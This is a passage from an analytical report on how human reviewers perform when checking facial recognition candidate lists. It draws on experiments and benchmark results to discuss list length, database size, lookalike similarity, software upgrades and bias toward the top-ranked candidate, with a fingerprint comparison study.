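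Encouraging reviewers to pick more readily would be a cleaner test of the two rules. If the cut-off drops from 2 to 1, hits rise from 67 to 83 per cent under the standard rule but fall from 64 to 55 per cent under the stopping rule, where the reviewer more often accepts a stranger before reaching the match.

The passport results do not show which rule the staff used. When fitted to the same hit and false alarm rates, the stopping rule predicts 17 to 19 points fewer misidentifications for examiners than for the other groups. The reported difference is 20 points, and the standard model's prediction is about equally close.

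Research on eyewitnesses favours the standard rule, though not decisively. Kaesler and colleagues fitted it to 22 experiments in which witnesses saw all the faces at once, and found no significant misfit in 20 of them. But the experiments averaged fewer than 90 such witnesses each, which is too few to detect small departures from the model. In simulations, the statistical tests usually rejected the wrong rule, but each simulated dataset had 20,000 line-ups, whereas the 24 passport reviewers completed 4,320 lists in total.

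McCormick (2022) tested people with line-ups of two to eight faces. The results supported the standard rule and ruled out a rival theory in which a witness either recognises a face or has to guess. Smith, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute-judgment models better predict eyewitness decision-making than do relative-judgment models*, reached a similar conclusion about relative choice. However, in four experiments, Baldassari, Mah and Lindsay (2019), in *Relative Vs. Absolute Judgment Strategies in Lineup Decision Making*, found similar rates of correct and false identifications whether they told people to judge relatively or absolutely. People may not have followed the instructions, or the two strategies may lead to much the same choices.

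### Where the assumptions are weak

The formulas multiply probabilities, which is valid only if the impressions are independent, and they probably aren't. A blurred probe image may make every candidate seem possible, and a distinctive one may make every stranger look wrong. Wixted, Vul and colleagues (2018), in *Models of lineup memory*, consider such correlations likely in line-ups, where the faces, like the software's candidates, resemble one another by design.

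Correlation greatly reduces the effect of list length. If the impressions of any two strangers on a list have a correlation of 0.5 and the cut-off is 2, the false alarm rate rises from 12 per cent with eight candidates to 38 per cent with 100. Under independence, it rises from 17 to 90 per cent. Correlated impressions tend to be strong or weak together, so when none of the first eight strangers exceeds the cut-off, the remaining ones are less likely to exceed it than they would be under independence.

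The model also assumes that all strangers are equally similar to the probe image on average. But software puts the closest faces first, so lengthening a list from eight to 100 mostly adds weaker lookalikes. If the extra 92 candidates averaged one standard deviation below the first eight, and impressions of each face were independent, false alarms would occur on 27 per cent of lists instead of 90 per cent. The 90 per cent in the worked example is therefore close to a worst case. With a fixed cut-off, longer lists still produce more false alarms under either of these changes, but the formulas alone cannot show how many more.

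Each candidate may also affect how a reviewer sees the others. Wixted and Mickes (2014), in *A Signal-Detection-Based Diagnostic-Feature Model of Eyewitness Identification*, argue that seeing faces together helps a witness disregard features that all the faces share. If every candidate has a beard, for example, the beard is no reason to choose one of them. Seeing the faces together would then increase *d′*, which is fixed in the model. A long list could instead reduce *d′* if the reviewer only glances at each face.

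Finally, most of the evidence for the model comes from memory experiments. Matching two photographs is a perceptual task that requires no memory of the person, as Yuen (2024) points out in *Face Matching Lineups*. The formulas work for any impression of resemblance, remembered or seen, but the model gives each candidate a single impression. A reviewer can look back at the probe image as often as time allows, and so can more easily recheck a promising face before picking it.

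## The effect of list length

According to the signal detection model, a reviewer who keeps the same cut-off will make more false alarms and fewer hits as the list grows. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, found both changes when they tested people on lists of different lengths. However, a longer list is also more likely to contain the true match, so these findings don't settle how long a list should be.

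### People do worse with 100 candidates

Heyer and colleagues ran two experiments, the first with inexperienced people and the second with experienced reviewers. Participants had to find an unfamiliar person on candidate lists of different lengths. With lists of 100 faces, both groups raised more false alarms, made fewer hits, were less confident in their decisions and took longer to reach them.

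False alarms rose while hits fell, which suggests that the long lists made the task itself harder. A change in caution doesn't easily explain this pattern, because hits and false alarms should both fall when people become more cautious and pick fewer faces, and both usually rise when people become less cautious.

The drop in confidence suggests that participants noticed the difficulty, but it did not make them careful enough to avoid wrongly picking strangers. They could always answer "not here" when unsure, yet on match-absent lists they gave that answer less often when there were 100 faces.

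Experience did not remove the problem either, which fits the passport results, where reviewers with years in the job scored about the same as untrained people. The effect may still have been smaller in one group than in the other. Heyer and colleagues describe the effect of list length as large but say it varied with the operational context, so adding the same number of faces might reduce accuracy by different amounts in a police force and a passport office.

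Longer lists also take more time to review. The students in the first passport experiment spent about ten seconds on each list of eight, or 1.25 seconds per face. At that pace, a list of 100 would take about two minutes and a list of 200 just over four. A reviewer with the passport office's workload of 60 lists a day would spend ten minutes a day on lists of eight and more than four hours on lists of 200. A reviewer who had to finish 100 faces within the 18 seconds that White and colleagues allowed for eight would have less than a fifth of a second per face.

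### Quick correct answers and late guesses

Heyer and colleagues also compared the speed and accuracy of people's answers and found that accurate answers came quickly. They concluded that people first search the list for the match, and if the search fails, they guess, which leads to many errors.

On a match-present list, a reviewer who notices the true match early picks it and moves on. A reviewer who overlooks it reaches the end of the list with perhaps two or three half-plausible faces in mind. Answering "not here" then produces a miss, and picking one of those faces usually produces a misidentification. On a match-absent list, the reviewer always reaches this stage unless a lookalike is convincing straight away, and any face they pick then is a false alarm.

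Guessing also becomes less likely to succeed as the list grows. Let *s* be the chance that the search succeeds and *g* the chance that a guess after a failed search lands on the true match. Then:

hit rate = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*

Suppose the search succeeds half the time and the reviewer otherwise picks a face at random. With eight candidates, *g* is 1/8 and the hit rate is 56 per cent. With 100 candidates, *g* is 1/100 and the hit rate is 50.5 per cent. The hit rate falls because there are almost no lucky guesses, although the search succeeds just as often. In practice, reviewers who guess favour faces that look somewhat like the probe image, but a list of 100 candidates contains many more such faces.

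This account seems to conflict with some of the research on eyewitnesses. McCormick's line-up experiments produced evidence against a theory in which a witness either recognises a face or has to guess. The two findings may be compatible because McCormick's line-ups had at most eight faces, and a person can compare eight faces with one another much more easily than 100.

A simpler explanation for the response times is that some lists are harder than others, perhaps because the photograph of the true match is old or blurred. People would answer slowly and often wrongly on hard lists even if they made every decision in the same way. The timing results are therefore a reason to distrust a selection made after a long search, but they are weaker evidence for a separate guessing process.

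In the test of face pairs that Towler and colleagues described, examiners needed 30 seconds per pair to outperform students, which is a reason not to hurry reviewers. Spending that long on each candidate is feasible with a few candidates, but would take 50 minutes with 100.

### When a longer list finds more matches

The passport system's chance of finding a match was the chance that the software listed it times the reviewers' hit rate. Both can change with the number of candidates, *L*, and their product is the net yield:

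net yield(*L*) = *P*(*L*) × *H*(*L*)

*P*(*L*) is the chance that the true match is in the first *L* places, and *H*(*L*) is the reviewer's hit rate on match-present lists of that length. Software tests measure only *P*(*L*), which equals 1 − FNIR(*N*, *L*, 0) in the notation of the benchmark reports. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) instead uses "hit rate" for how often the software returns the match, whether or not a person would recognise it.

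*P*(*L*) can only rise or stay level as the list grows, because a list of 50 includes everyone on the list of eight. In Heyer and colleagues' experiments, *H*(*L*) fell. Lengthening the list therefore increases the net yield only if the proportional gain in *P* is larger than the proportional loss in *H*:

*P*(long) ÷ *P*(short) > *H*(short) ÷ *H*(long)

The numbers in this example are invented. An agency considers replacing its lists of eight candidates with lists of 50, which would lower its reviewers' hit rate from 60 to 52 per cent. For simplicity, the hit rates are the same for good and poor photographs.

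| Photographs (invented figures) | Candidates | True match on the list | Hit rate | Net yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 8 | 99.8% | 60% | 59.9% |
| Good | 50 | 99.9% | 52% | 51.9% |
| Poor | 8 | 70% | 60% | 42.0% |
| Poor | 50 | 85% | 52% | 44.2% |

With good photographs, the longer list is clearly worse. In every thousand searches, it lets the software add one match but causes the reviewers to lose about 80. With poor photographs, the longer list is slightly better, and would remain so as long as the hit rate stayed above 49.4 per cent.

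Even then, the agency might not want the longer list. Suppose it makes 1,000 searches with poor photographs, and only 100 of them are for people in the database. With the longer list, reviewers find about two more of those 100 people. If the false alarm rate also rises from 40 to 55 per cent, they pick 135 more strangers in the other 900 searches. A detective hunting a murderer might accept those extra errors if other officers could rule the strangers out quickly. A passport office would find them much harder to justify, since nearly all its applicants are honest and a longer list can only do harm when there is no match to find.

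*P*(*L*) cannot exceed 100 per cent, which limits what a longer list can achieve. The estimated net yield for the passport reviewers and their software was 44 per cent. A list long enough to include every match would have yielded less than that if it had pushed the hit rate below 44 per cent.

The formula treats *H*(*L*) as a single number, but a reviewer's chance of recognising the match may depend on its rank. If *p*(*r*) is the chance that the match is at rank *r*, and *h*(*r*, *L*) is the chance that the reviewer picks it from there on a list of *L*, the net yield is:

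*p*(1) × *h*(1, *L*) + *p*(2) × *h*(2, *L*) + … + *p*(*L*) × *h*(*L*, *L*)

Adding one more place to the list adds one more term to this sum. It may also make every earlier term a little smaller, because the reviewer has one more stranger to tell apart from the match. The new term is likely to be small because the software rarely puts the match so far down, and when it does, the photograph is often one that people find difficult too. An experiment that inserts the true match regardless of its similarity score may therefore overestimate how many of the extra matches reviewers would find.

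### How many matches stand below rank 1

With good photographs, current software ranks the true match so high that the lower ranks add almost nothing. The clearest figures come from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, which tested two products for the Home Office. The first was a version of Cognitec's DBScan, which British police use to search their national database and which belongs to the same product line that White and colleagues used. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), NPL reports 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 images. The software put the true match first in 3,510 searches and second in two. In the remaining search, it could not extract a template from the probe image, so a longer list would not have helped.

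A list of two would therefore have contained every match the software could find. Extending it to 200 would have added 198 candidates to each search but no more matches. The second product, from the company Idemia, did even better. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that it ranked the true match first in all 3,513 searches.

These searches were fairly easy. The 401 volunteers were in focus with their eyes open, and their faces were large in the image, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Some wore sunglasses or hats, and the lighting varied, but the researchers had collected the photographs for one study in 2022, so the faces had little time to age between pictures. The database was also much smaller than a national passport collection.

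In NIST's tests, which use larger databases, the best algorithms in 2021 failed to rank the true match first in about 0.1 per cent of searches with good portraits. Extending the list from 1 to 50 candidates could therefore have raised the hit rate by at most about 0.1 percentage points. Grother and colleagues also found that miss rates generally rose slowly as the database grew. Ageing had a larger effect. As the time between photographs increased, the algorithms more often ranked a stranger first instead of the true match.

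Poor photographs leave much more room for improvement. Grother and colleagues included images from self-service kiosks, where faces were often cut off at the edge or tilted steeply downwards. Even the more accurate algorithms often had error rates above 20 per cent on these images.

| Test | Searches | Match at rank 1 | Most that lower ranks could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPL, Cognitec | Good photographs, 180,000 images | 99.91% | 0.06 points, all of it at rank 2 |
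| NPL, Idemia | The same photographs | 100% | Nothing |
| NIST, best algorithms in 2021 | Good portraits, 12 million people | About 99.9% | About 0.1 points |
| NIST, more accurate algorithms in 2021 | Kiosk photographs | Often below 80% | 20 points or more |

The last row is only an upper limit. A match that isn't at rank 1 could be at rank 3, where a short list would include it, or at rank 30,000, where no usable list would. Grother gave examples of both in his 2026 talk, after showing how many of his own photographs the algorithms could match to his 2004 portrait. For one of the photographs that still caused trouble, the match was not in the first 50 places. For another, a single algorithm found him at rank 15. For a third, he was at rank 1 but with a weak score.

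Only the second of these cases supports using a list longer than eight candidates. The first would need a list of more than 50, and the third would need only one candidate. One man's photographs cannot show how common each case is, but they show why a high error rate at rank 1 does not guarantee a large gain by rank 50.

NIST reported in 2019 that for at least 5 per cent of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones. Someone therefore has to review these results, but that does not by itself justify showing the reviewer many faces.

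The room for improvement on poor photographs has probably shrunk since 2021, because the software keeps getting better. In his talk, Grother described the gains as broad and durable, although very poor photographs still caused some of the remaining errors. But not all agencies have the latest software. Grother and colleagues found that, depending on the algorithm, error rates for the same kind of search ranged from a few tenths of one per cent to more than 50 per cent. An agency with a weak algorithm has more matches lower in its rankings, so it has more to gain from a long list, although it would gain more by replacing the software.

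### How many candidates real systems return

British police may see far longer lists than the NPL results would justify for good photographs. For both products, NPL assumed that a search made after a crime would return up to 200 candidates, but noted that lists may be somewhat shorter in practice. The number depends on the case. More than one officer typically reviews the results, such as a face recognition officer and then the investigator.

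Police can also search on the spot by photographing a person with a phone and sending the image to the database. For these searches NPL assumed a list of up to six candidates, which the officer checks alone. The shorter list makes sense in terms of *P*(*L*), because an officer with a phone can usually get a clear photograph, and can ask to take another if the first is poor, so the match is likely to be at or near the top. An investigator with a still from a security camera cannot retake the image, and a match at rank 60 might be the only lead in the case.

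Passport lists appear to be closer in length to those in the phone searches. *Selecting police super-recognisers* describes a test with eight faces as a model of passport officers' daily work, and White and colleagues also used eight faces in their experiments. Current lists may be longer or shorter.

A list of 200 photographs from NPL's database could show the same person several times. The database held about 180,000 police images of roughly 116,000 people, because some had been in custody more than once. Extra photographs of the right person might help a reviewer by showing a different pose or age to compare with the probe image, but those of a lookalike might make the wrong person seem more familiar.

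Other agencies use a minimum score to limit how many candidates reach their reviewers, which used to make them miss a considerable number of matches. In tests that NIST published in 2010, with a database of 1.6 million, the best algorithm found 89 per cent of matches when the threshold allowed an average of one false candidate in every two searches. When the threshold allowed only one in every ten, the best result fell to 85 per cent.

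The number of true matches lost by shortening candidate lists now depends heavily on the product. In NPL's tests, Idemia's algorithm had a range of thresholds at which every search for someone in the database returned the true match and every search for someone absent returned an empty list. At a threshold of 0.9, Cognitec's software also returned no strangers in searches for absent people, but it returned only 91.9 per cent of the true matches. A fixed list of two candidates would have kept 99.97 per cent, but reviewers would have had to reject two strangers in every search for someone who wasn't in the database.

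### A direction but no best length

Heyer and colleagues' results support shorter lists over lists of 100 for both inexperienced and experienced reviewers, but they do not show which length is best. Hits might fall steadily with each added face, or they might stay level until the list is too long to take in at a glance and then drop. Cutting a list from 20 faces to ten would increase hits in the first case but might not in the second.

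This uncertainty matters less when the photographs are good and the software is strong. If 99.9 per cent of matches are at rank 1, a longer list can add at most 0.1 per cent of matches, so it loses more than it gains if the hit rate falls by more than about one part in a thousand. No experiment with human reviewers could measure so small a fall, but Heyer and colleagues describe a much larger effect, which leaves little doubt that 100 candidates are too many in such searches. It is less clear whether reviewers should see five candidates, two or only one, because they might take a single face as the software's answer and be less willing to reject it.

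With poor photographs, it is unclear even whether a longer list helps or hurts. A list of 50 might include many matches that a list of eight would leave out, or most of the missing matches might be beyond rank 50 as well. Each agency could check this by searching with old, blurred or badly angled photographs of people it has already identified and recording the rank of each true match. It would then need to show its reviewers the same lists at several lengths, including enough lists without the true match to measure how many more strangers reviewers pick as the list grows.

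## The effect of similarity among candidates

The strangers on a candidate list are there because the software scored them as similar to the person in the probe image. A reviewer therefore has to reject the faces that are easiest to mistake for that person. Larger databases contain closer lookalikes, and better algorithms may be better at finding them, so both can make the reviewer's task harder.

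### Why larger databases produce closer lookalikes

In a database of 10,000 strangers, the highest-scoring one has a one-in-10,000 resemblance to the person in the probe image. In a database of a million, the top stranger has a one-in-a-million resemblance, and even the eighth has a one-in-125,000 resemblance. But the true match's resemblance to the probe image doesn't depend on the size of the database.

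The experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, in which untrained people judged single pairs of faces, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. They sorted pairs of strangers into three bands according to how rarely two strangers score so high. The bands happen to line up with the eight closest strangers in databases of three sizes:

| Strangers in the database | Resemblance of the eight closest | Pairs of strangers wrongly judged "same person" |
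|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 to 8 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 to 8 in 100,000 | About 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 to 8 in 1,000,000 | 21% |

(The middle figure follows from the sensitivity and criterion that Edakoth and colleagues give for that band.)

The first tenfold increase barely changes the error rate, but the second doubles it. These rates are probably a little too high for a whole list, because Edakoth and colleagues used only the three highest-scoring pairs in each band for each algorithm. The rates also come from pairs, and a person reviewing eight candidates may be more cautious about each one.

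Real databases can hold many more than a million photographs. Police in Michigan searched about 49 million in the case that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. Edakoth and colleagues expected people to do even worse with rarer resemblances, but their collection of about 2,000 faces contained too few of them.

*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* describes a direct test of the effect of database size, using police line-ups instead of candidate lists. Each of 104 students learned a man's face from photographs, took a short break and then looked for him among six faces shown one at a time. In line-ups that did not include him, one face was the top-ranked stranger from a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. The other five faces were the same for all three databases.

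The stranger's average similarity score was 0.18 with the smallest database, 0.25 with the middle one and 0.41 with the largest. Students picked that stranger in 17 of 208 line-ups (about 8 per cent), 18 of 208 (about 9 per cent) and 21 of 104 (about 20 per cent), respectively. As in the table above, the error rate barely changed between the smallest and middle databases, then roughly doubled with the largest.

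Database size may not explain all of that jump. The largest database came from a later release of the photograph collection, and the line-ups based on it used two different men as targets. Students also picked one of the other five faces more often in these line-ups (42 per cent of cases, compared with 32 to 34 per cent). That difference was not statistically reliable, but a closer lookalike in the sixth place doesn't obviously explain it. Some of the men may have been harder to remember, which would not be a problem for a reviewer with the probe image on the screen.

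### Lists chosen by people and lists chosen by software

Before researchers tested people on the output of search software, they usually selected the non-matching faces themselves. In *Verification of face identities from images captured on video* (1999), Bruce, Henderson and colleagues showed people a young man's face and an array of ten faces, and asked whether he was in the array. The photographs were sharp, the men faced the camera in similar light, and the two pictures of each man were taken only minutes apart. People still made errors on about 30 per cent of the arrays, compared with about half of the passport lists.

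*Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) summarises two later experiments with arrays of ten faces. In the first, people found 88 per cent of the true matches and raised false alarms on 23 per cent of the arrays that contained no match. In the second, the rates were 71 and 37 per cent. Untrained people did worse on the passport lists, with an estimated 51 per cent hits and 56 per cent false alarms, even though those lists were shorter, which should have reduced false alarms.

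White and colleagues blamed part of this on ageing, but not the errors on match-absent lists, which contain no earlier photograph of the person. They attributed those errors to the choice of strangers. Software had picked them from more than a million passport photographs, rather than people picking them from a small collection. As support, they noted that ageing had also affected only match-present trials in earlier work, including *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014).

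The argument rules out a direct effect of ageing, but ageing could still cause false alarms indirectly. A reviewer who expects the photographs to be up to ten years apart has good reason to overlook a different hairline or a heavier jaw. Since the reviewer doesn't know which lists contain a match, they would apply the same tolerance to strangers on match-absent lists.

In the signal detection model, if impressions of the faces are independent, a false alarm rate of 23 per cent with ten candidates means that each stranger had a 2.6 per cent chance of passing the reviewer's cut-off. A rate of 56 per cent with eight candidates means a chance of about 10 per cent. The false alarm rate can't show whether closer lookalikes or a more lenient cut-off caused this increase, because the model measures the cut-off relative to the average stranger.

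The passport results are some evidence against leniency. Faces change most in childhood, so reviewers who made allowances for age should have made the largest ones for children and raised the most false alarms on children's lists. But students correctly rejected match-absent lists about as often for children as for adults. This isn't conclusive, since the software may have found weaker lookalikes for the children, which would have hidden the effect.

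Another weakness of comparing the two kinds of list across separate studies is that the studies differed in many other ways. The passport photographs were small on the screen and showed people of many ages, and students in the first experiment worked through 300 lists. Edakoth and colleagues avoided most of these problems by using portraits of uniformly high quality and changing only how much the strangers resembled each other. The increase in errors they found, from 8.5 to 21 per cent, is therefore better evidence that lookalikes matter than the difference between the 1999 arrays and the passport lists.

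Edakoth and colleagues also compared their pairs with those in the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard test of face matching. For the test's current version, software proposed the pairs and people then chose among them. People's *d′* was between 1.64 and 1.75 on that test, compared with 1.24 on Edakoth and colleagues' closest pairs and 1.81 on their least similar ones. Strangers chosen by software are therefore not always harder to reject. The difficulty depends on how rare a resemblance the software can find, which depends on how many faces it can search.

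White and colleagues are probably right that the software's choice of strangers raised the false alarm rate, but nobody knows how much of the difference it explains. An experiment could measure this by giving the same participants match-absent lists for the same probe images, some with strangers from a small collection and others with strangers from the full database. Participants would have the same reasons to allow for ageing in both kinds of list, so any difference in false alarms would be due to the strangers.

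### Why reviewers did better on non-Caucasian faces

Another result from the passport experiments may also bear on database size. People usually find it harder to match faces of an ethnicity other than their own, and White and colleagues expected the same in their study. Three judges coded the ethnicity of the 720 people whose photographs served as probe images in the second experiment. Contrary to this expectation, average accuracy was higher for the 133 non-Caucasian people (52.3 per cent) than for the 587 Caucasian people (48.1 per cent).

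The improvement came from fewer wrong selections. Participants made clearly fewer misidentifications when the probe image showed a non-Caucasian person. They also raised fewer false alarms, though that difference was of borderline statistical significance. The pattern did not differ reliably between untrained people, reviewers and examiners.

White and colleagues suggested that the make-up of the database was responsible. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so in a database of a million, the software could search about 750,000 Caucasian faces for a Caucasian person's lookalike. For a non-Caucasian person, it could search at most 250,000, and far fewer if the person belonged to a small minority. The closest stranger might then be the best match among 50,000 faces instead of 750,000.

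According to *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, search accuracy depends most on how many people in the database belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image. Doubling the number of men in the database would make searches for men less accurate but barely affect searches for women.

The software may instead have been worse at measuring resemblance between non-Caucasian faces. White and colleagues cited earlier work showing that an algorithm's accuracy depends on the ethnic make-up of the faces it was trained on. An algorithm trained on few faces from a group might choose poor lookalikes for members of that group, even if the database contained many of them. Both explanations predict fewer wrong selections. Searching equal numbers of faces from each group would distinguish between them, because the difference should disappear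 if group size was the cause.

White and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance and were not certain of their explanation. If it is right, the effect won't always favour minorities. In a police database where a minority is heavily over-represented, its members would tend to have closer lookalikes than they would in a database that reflected the general population. A reviewer would then be more likely to pick the wrong person from that group, even if the reviewer and the software were equally good with every group.

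### Newer algorithms can make lists harder

If reviewing is difficult because of the strangers the software selects, a better algorithm could make it more difficult even with the same database. Clothier, Michalski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse?* Forty novices each judged 120 lists of eight candidates, half produced by an older algorithm and half by a newer one from the same company. Each algorithm's lists therefore received 2,400 judgements from the same people.

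The novices made more errors on the newer algorithm's lists, mostly by picking a wrong face. They also took longer and were less confident. As with long lists, a change in caution alone doesn't explain the result, because hits and correct rejections both fell. More likely, the non-matching faces returned by the newer algorithm looked more like the person in the probe image.

Pose, expression and lighting strongly affected the scores of early face recognition software. An older algorithm might therefore give a high rank to a stranger photographed in the same light as the person in the search photo, and a reviewer could dismiss that stranger at a glance. The top candidates from a newer algorithm unaffected by lighting are instead people with similar faces.

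As in Heyer and colleagues' experiments with lists of 100 candidates, people were less confident and yet picked more strangers.

Comparing two algorithms from one company isn't enough to conclude that newer algorithms in general make reviewers' work harder. Edakoth and colleagues found that four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy differed greatly in how hard they made the task for people. For the closest lookalikes, the published sensitivity and criterion imply that people wrongly answered "same person" about 17 per cent of the time with the easiest algorithm and 29 per cent with the hardest. Reviewers may therefore find the task much harder with one product than with another that has the same benchmark score.

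The difference between those algorithms may be partly due to chance. Each algorithm contributed only three pairs of strangers to the closest band, so one unusually similar pair could have raised that algorithm's error rate considerably. About 200 people judged each algorithm's pairs, so the error rate for those particular faces is fairly precise, but it is weak evidence of how people would do with other faces from the same algorithm. Clothier and colleagues used far more lists, so their comparison depends less on a few faces.

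The participants were novices, and the effect might be smaller for trained examiners. Examiners' main advantage on the passport lists was that they picked fewer strangers, and closer lookalikes test that skill. But closer lookalikes may also have fewer visible differences for even an examiner to find. Reviewers and untrained people scored similarly on the passport lists, so the result probably applies to ordinary reviewers.

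### Why the whole system may still improve

A newer algorithm also lists the true match more often. A reviewer can't find a match that isn't on the list, so some loss of human accuracy may be acceptable.

In the passport figures, the software listed about 90 per cent of matches and reviewers picked out an estimated 49 per cent of those, so the whole system found an estimated 44 per cent. If a newer algorithm listed 99.9 per cent, the system would find fewer matches than before only if the reviewers' hit rate fell below about 44 per cent.

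The newer algorithm would also prevent some wrong selections. In 100 searches for people in the database, the old software would produce ten lists without the person's photograph. Reviewers wrongly selected someone from about half of the lists that lacked a match, so those ten lists would lead to roughly five wrong selections. Nearly all of these would disappear if the software almost always listed the match, though harder lists could add new misidentifications.

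This defence is weaker for an agency that already has good software. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a talk from the software company ROC, reported that accuracy in one-to-one comparisons of mugshots had hardly changed in three years, while the error rate for border photographs had fallen by a factor of about 1.5. The gains in database searches may differ, but suppose an upgrade reduces the share of matches missing from an agency's candidate lists by the same factor, from 3 to 2 per cent. If reviewers found half of the matches they saw before the upgrade, they would find fewer matches overall once their hit rate fell below about 49.5 per cent. With old or blurred photographs, there may be far more missing matches to recover, so the upgrade could easily be worthwhile.

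When the person searched for is not in the database, a fixed-length list contains no correct match, so closer lookalikes can only make selection errors more likely. Better software, however, makes it more practical to use a threshold that returns no candidates for most of these searches. NIST tested a Clearview AI algorithm on a database of 1.6 million people, using border photographs taken 10 to 15 years apart. At a high threshold, only about one in 100 searches for an absent person returned any candidates.

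Even if reviewers then picked a stranger from 80 per cent of the remaining lists, they would make fewer than one false alarm per 100 such searches. The passport reviewers made about 53 per 100. The few strangers who pass a high threshold are the closest lookalikes, which Edakoth and colleagues found hardest to reject, so reviewers need to take particular care with these lists even though there are few of them. The threshold also removes some true matches.

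Finding out whether an upgrade helps requires testing the software and the reviewers together, because a software benchmark or a test of people on prepared lists covers only one of the two steps. Researchers would run the same probe images through the old and new algorithms on the same full-sized database, then give reviewers the unaltered lists, including those that omit the true match. No reviewer would see the same probe image twice.

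They would then count two things for each algorithm:

- **Matches found:** the share of searches for people in the database in which the reviewer picks the true match. A match that never reaches the list counts as not found, even if the reviewer correctly answers "not here".
- **Strangers picked:** the share of all searches in which the reviewer picks the wrong person, counted separately for people who are in the database and people who are not. A search that returns an empty list stays in the total.

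Upgrading to a new algorithm is an improvement if it finds more matches and leads to fewer wrong selections, even if reviewers do worse on each list. If it finds more matches but reviewers also select the wrong person more often, whether to upgrade depends on how much harm a wrong selection does in the agency's work. Edakoth and colleagues recommend that agencies consider how well people catch an algorithm's errors before choosing it, but biometric testing standards still focus on the algorithm alone.

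## The position of the true match, and whether reviewers over-pick the first candidate

Current software puts the true match at rank 1 in nearly every search with a good photograph, so reviewers have reason to expect it there. But if the person in the probe image is not in the database, the first candidate is someone else, and a reviewer who favours the first candidate will tend to identify the wrong person.

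Ordinary searches can't show whether reviewers favour the first candidate too much. US police systems typically list candidates in rank order, with or without scores, according to an expert's affidavit published by NACDL (2019), the US association of criminal defence lawyers. So the first face a reviewer sees is also the one the software scored highest, and often the one that looks most like the probe image.

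### Three reasons for picking the first candidate

Viewing order could favour the first candidate. People usually start at the top, and someone who stops at the first plausible face doesn't examine the others properly. Even someone who checks every face may have less patience by the eighth, and less still by the 200th.

Trust in the ranking is a separate cause. A reviewer who knows that the software ranked a face first may require less resemblance before accepting it, or may look harder for matching features.

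The top face may also look most like the person in the probe image. A reviewer who picks it for that reason is not showing bias, but the pick is still wrong if the face belongs to someone else.

Reviewers can pick the top candidates more often simply because those faces look more like the probe image. In the signal detection model, the passport reviewers had a cut-off of about 1.3. If eight strangers on a match-absent list are equally similar to the probe, each position receives 12.5 per cent of the false alarms. If the rank-1 stranger's average strength is 0.3 standard deviations higher than the others', that face receives about 20 per cent. On ordinary lists, reviewers would then pick the top face 60 per cent more often than an even split would give, even if order and trust had no influence.

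An experimenter can separate the causes by shuffling the faces and varying what reviewers believe about the order. The percentages in this example are invented:

| Order of the eight faces | What reviewers believe | What could favour first place | False alarms on the first face |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software's ranking | The list is ranked | Order, trust and resemblance | 40% |
| Random | The list is ranked | Order and trust | 25% |
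| Random | The order is random | Order | 15% |

An even split would again be 12.5 per cent, so in this example viewing order adds 2.5 percentage points, trust adds 10 and resemblance adds 15. The subtraction works only if the size of each effect doesn't depend on the others. The effect of trust might depend on resemblance, since trust may matter most when the top face already looks plausible.

Experimenters can also study trust in the software by labelling a randomly chosen face as its top match and showing that face in a randomly chosen position. If people pick the labelled face more often wherever it appears, they are responding to the label rather than the position.

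When a candidate list contains the true match, experimenters can vary its position and count how often reviewers identify it. Its resemblance to the probe image doesn't change with position, so any drop in correct identifications must come from the order of the candidates or from reviewers' trust in the ranking.

### A fingerprint experiment that moved the match

The closest direct test used fingerprints. Police can search a fingerprint from a crime scene against a database with an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS). The system returns a ranked list of similar prints, and an examiner compares them with the print from the scene.

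Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, gave prepared lists to 23 fingerprint examiners as part of their normal casework. There were 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons, or 15 candidates per list and an average of 160 lists per examiner. Some lists included the matching print, which the researchers placed at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. They published the results in a journal in 2012 with two other colleagues.

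Fingerprint examiners were more likely to overlook the matching print when it was low on the list. They either wrongly excluded it, which is the fingerprint equivalent of a miss, or called the comparison inconclusive. Position had a stronger effect when they spent less time on the comparison.

False identifications, in which an examiner declares that prints from two different fingers match, were more common at the top of the list. Examiners made some of these errors even though the correct print was further down. The scores of the matching prints had no effect on their decisions.

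The researchers decided where each matching print went in the list, so resemblance can't explain why examiners overlooked matches near the bottom. Viewing order and trust in the ranking are both possible explanations, but the experiment could not separate them, because examiners doing casework would normally assume that the list ran from the best candidate to the worst.

The lack of any effect from scores doesn't rule out that examiners trusted the software. If they deferred to it, a high score should have influenced them too, but someone who already knows that a print is ranked first may learn little more from its score.

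The link with comparison time is equally ambiguous. An examiner may hurry through the last few prints because of fatigue or because the match is usually higher up. Gibb and Riemen (2023) warn about the second possibility in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. They argue that if 95 per cent of matches are at rank 1, examiners may pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them altogether. Their warning draws on published research and on experience with the Dutch police's fingerprint database, which Riemen manages.

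The cause of the false identifications at the top is less clear. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, say that the fingerprint researchers randomised the order of the search results and that examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top. If the whole list was in random order, resemblance can't explain why the false identifications clustered there.

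However, Dror and Wertheim describe moving only the matching print. If they left the other prints in the software's order, those near the top were also the closest non-matches, so wrong selections would have clustered there to some extent even without position bias. The fingerprint experiment is therefore stronger evidence that examiners miss matches placed low in the list than that they wrongly select prints because they are placed high.

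### What may not carry over to faces

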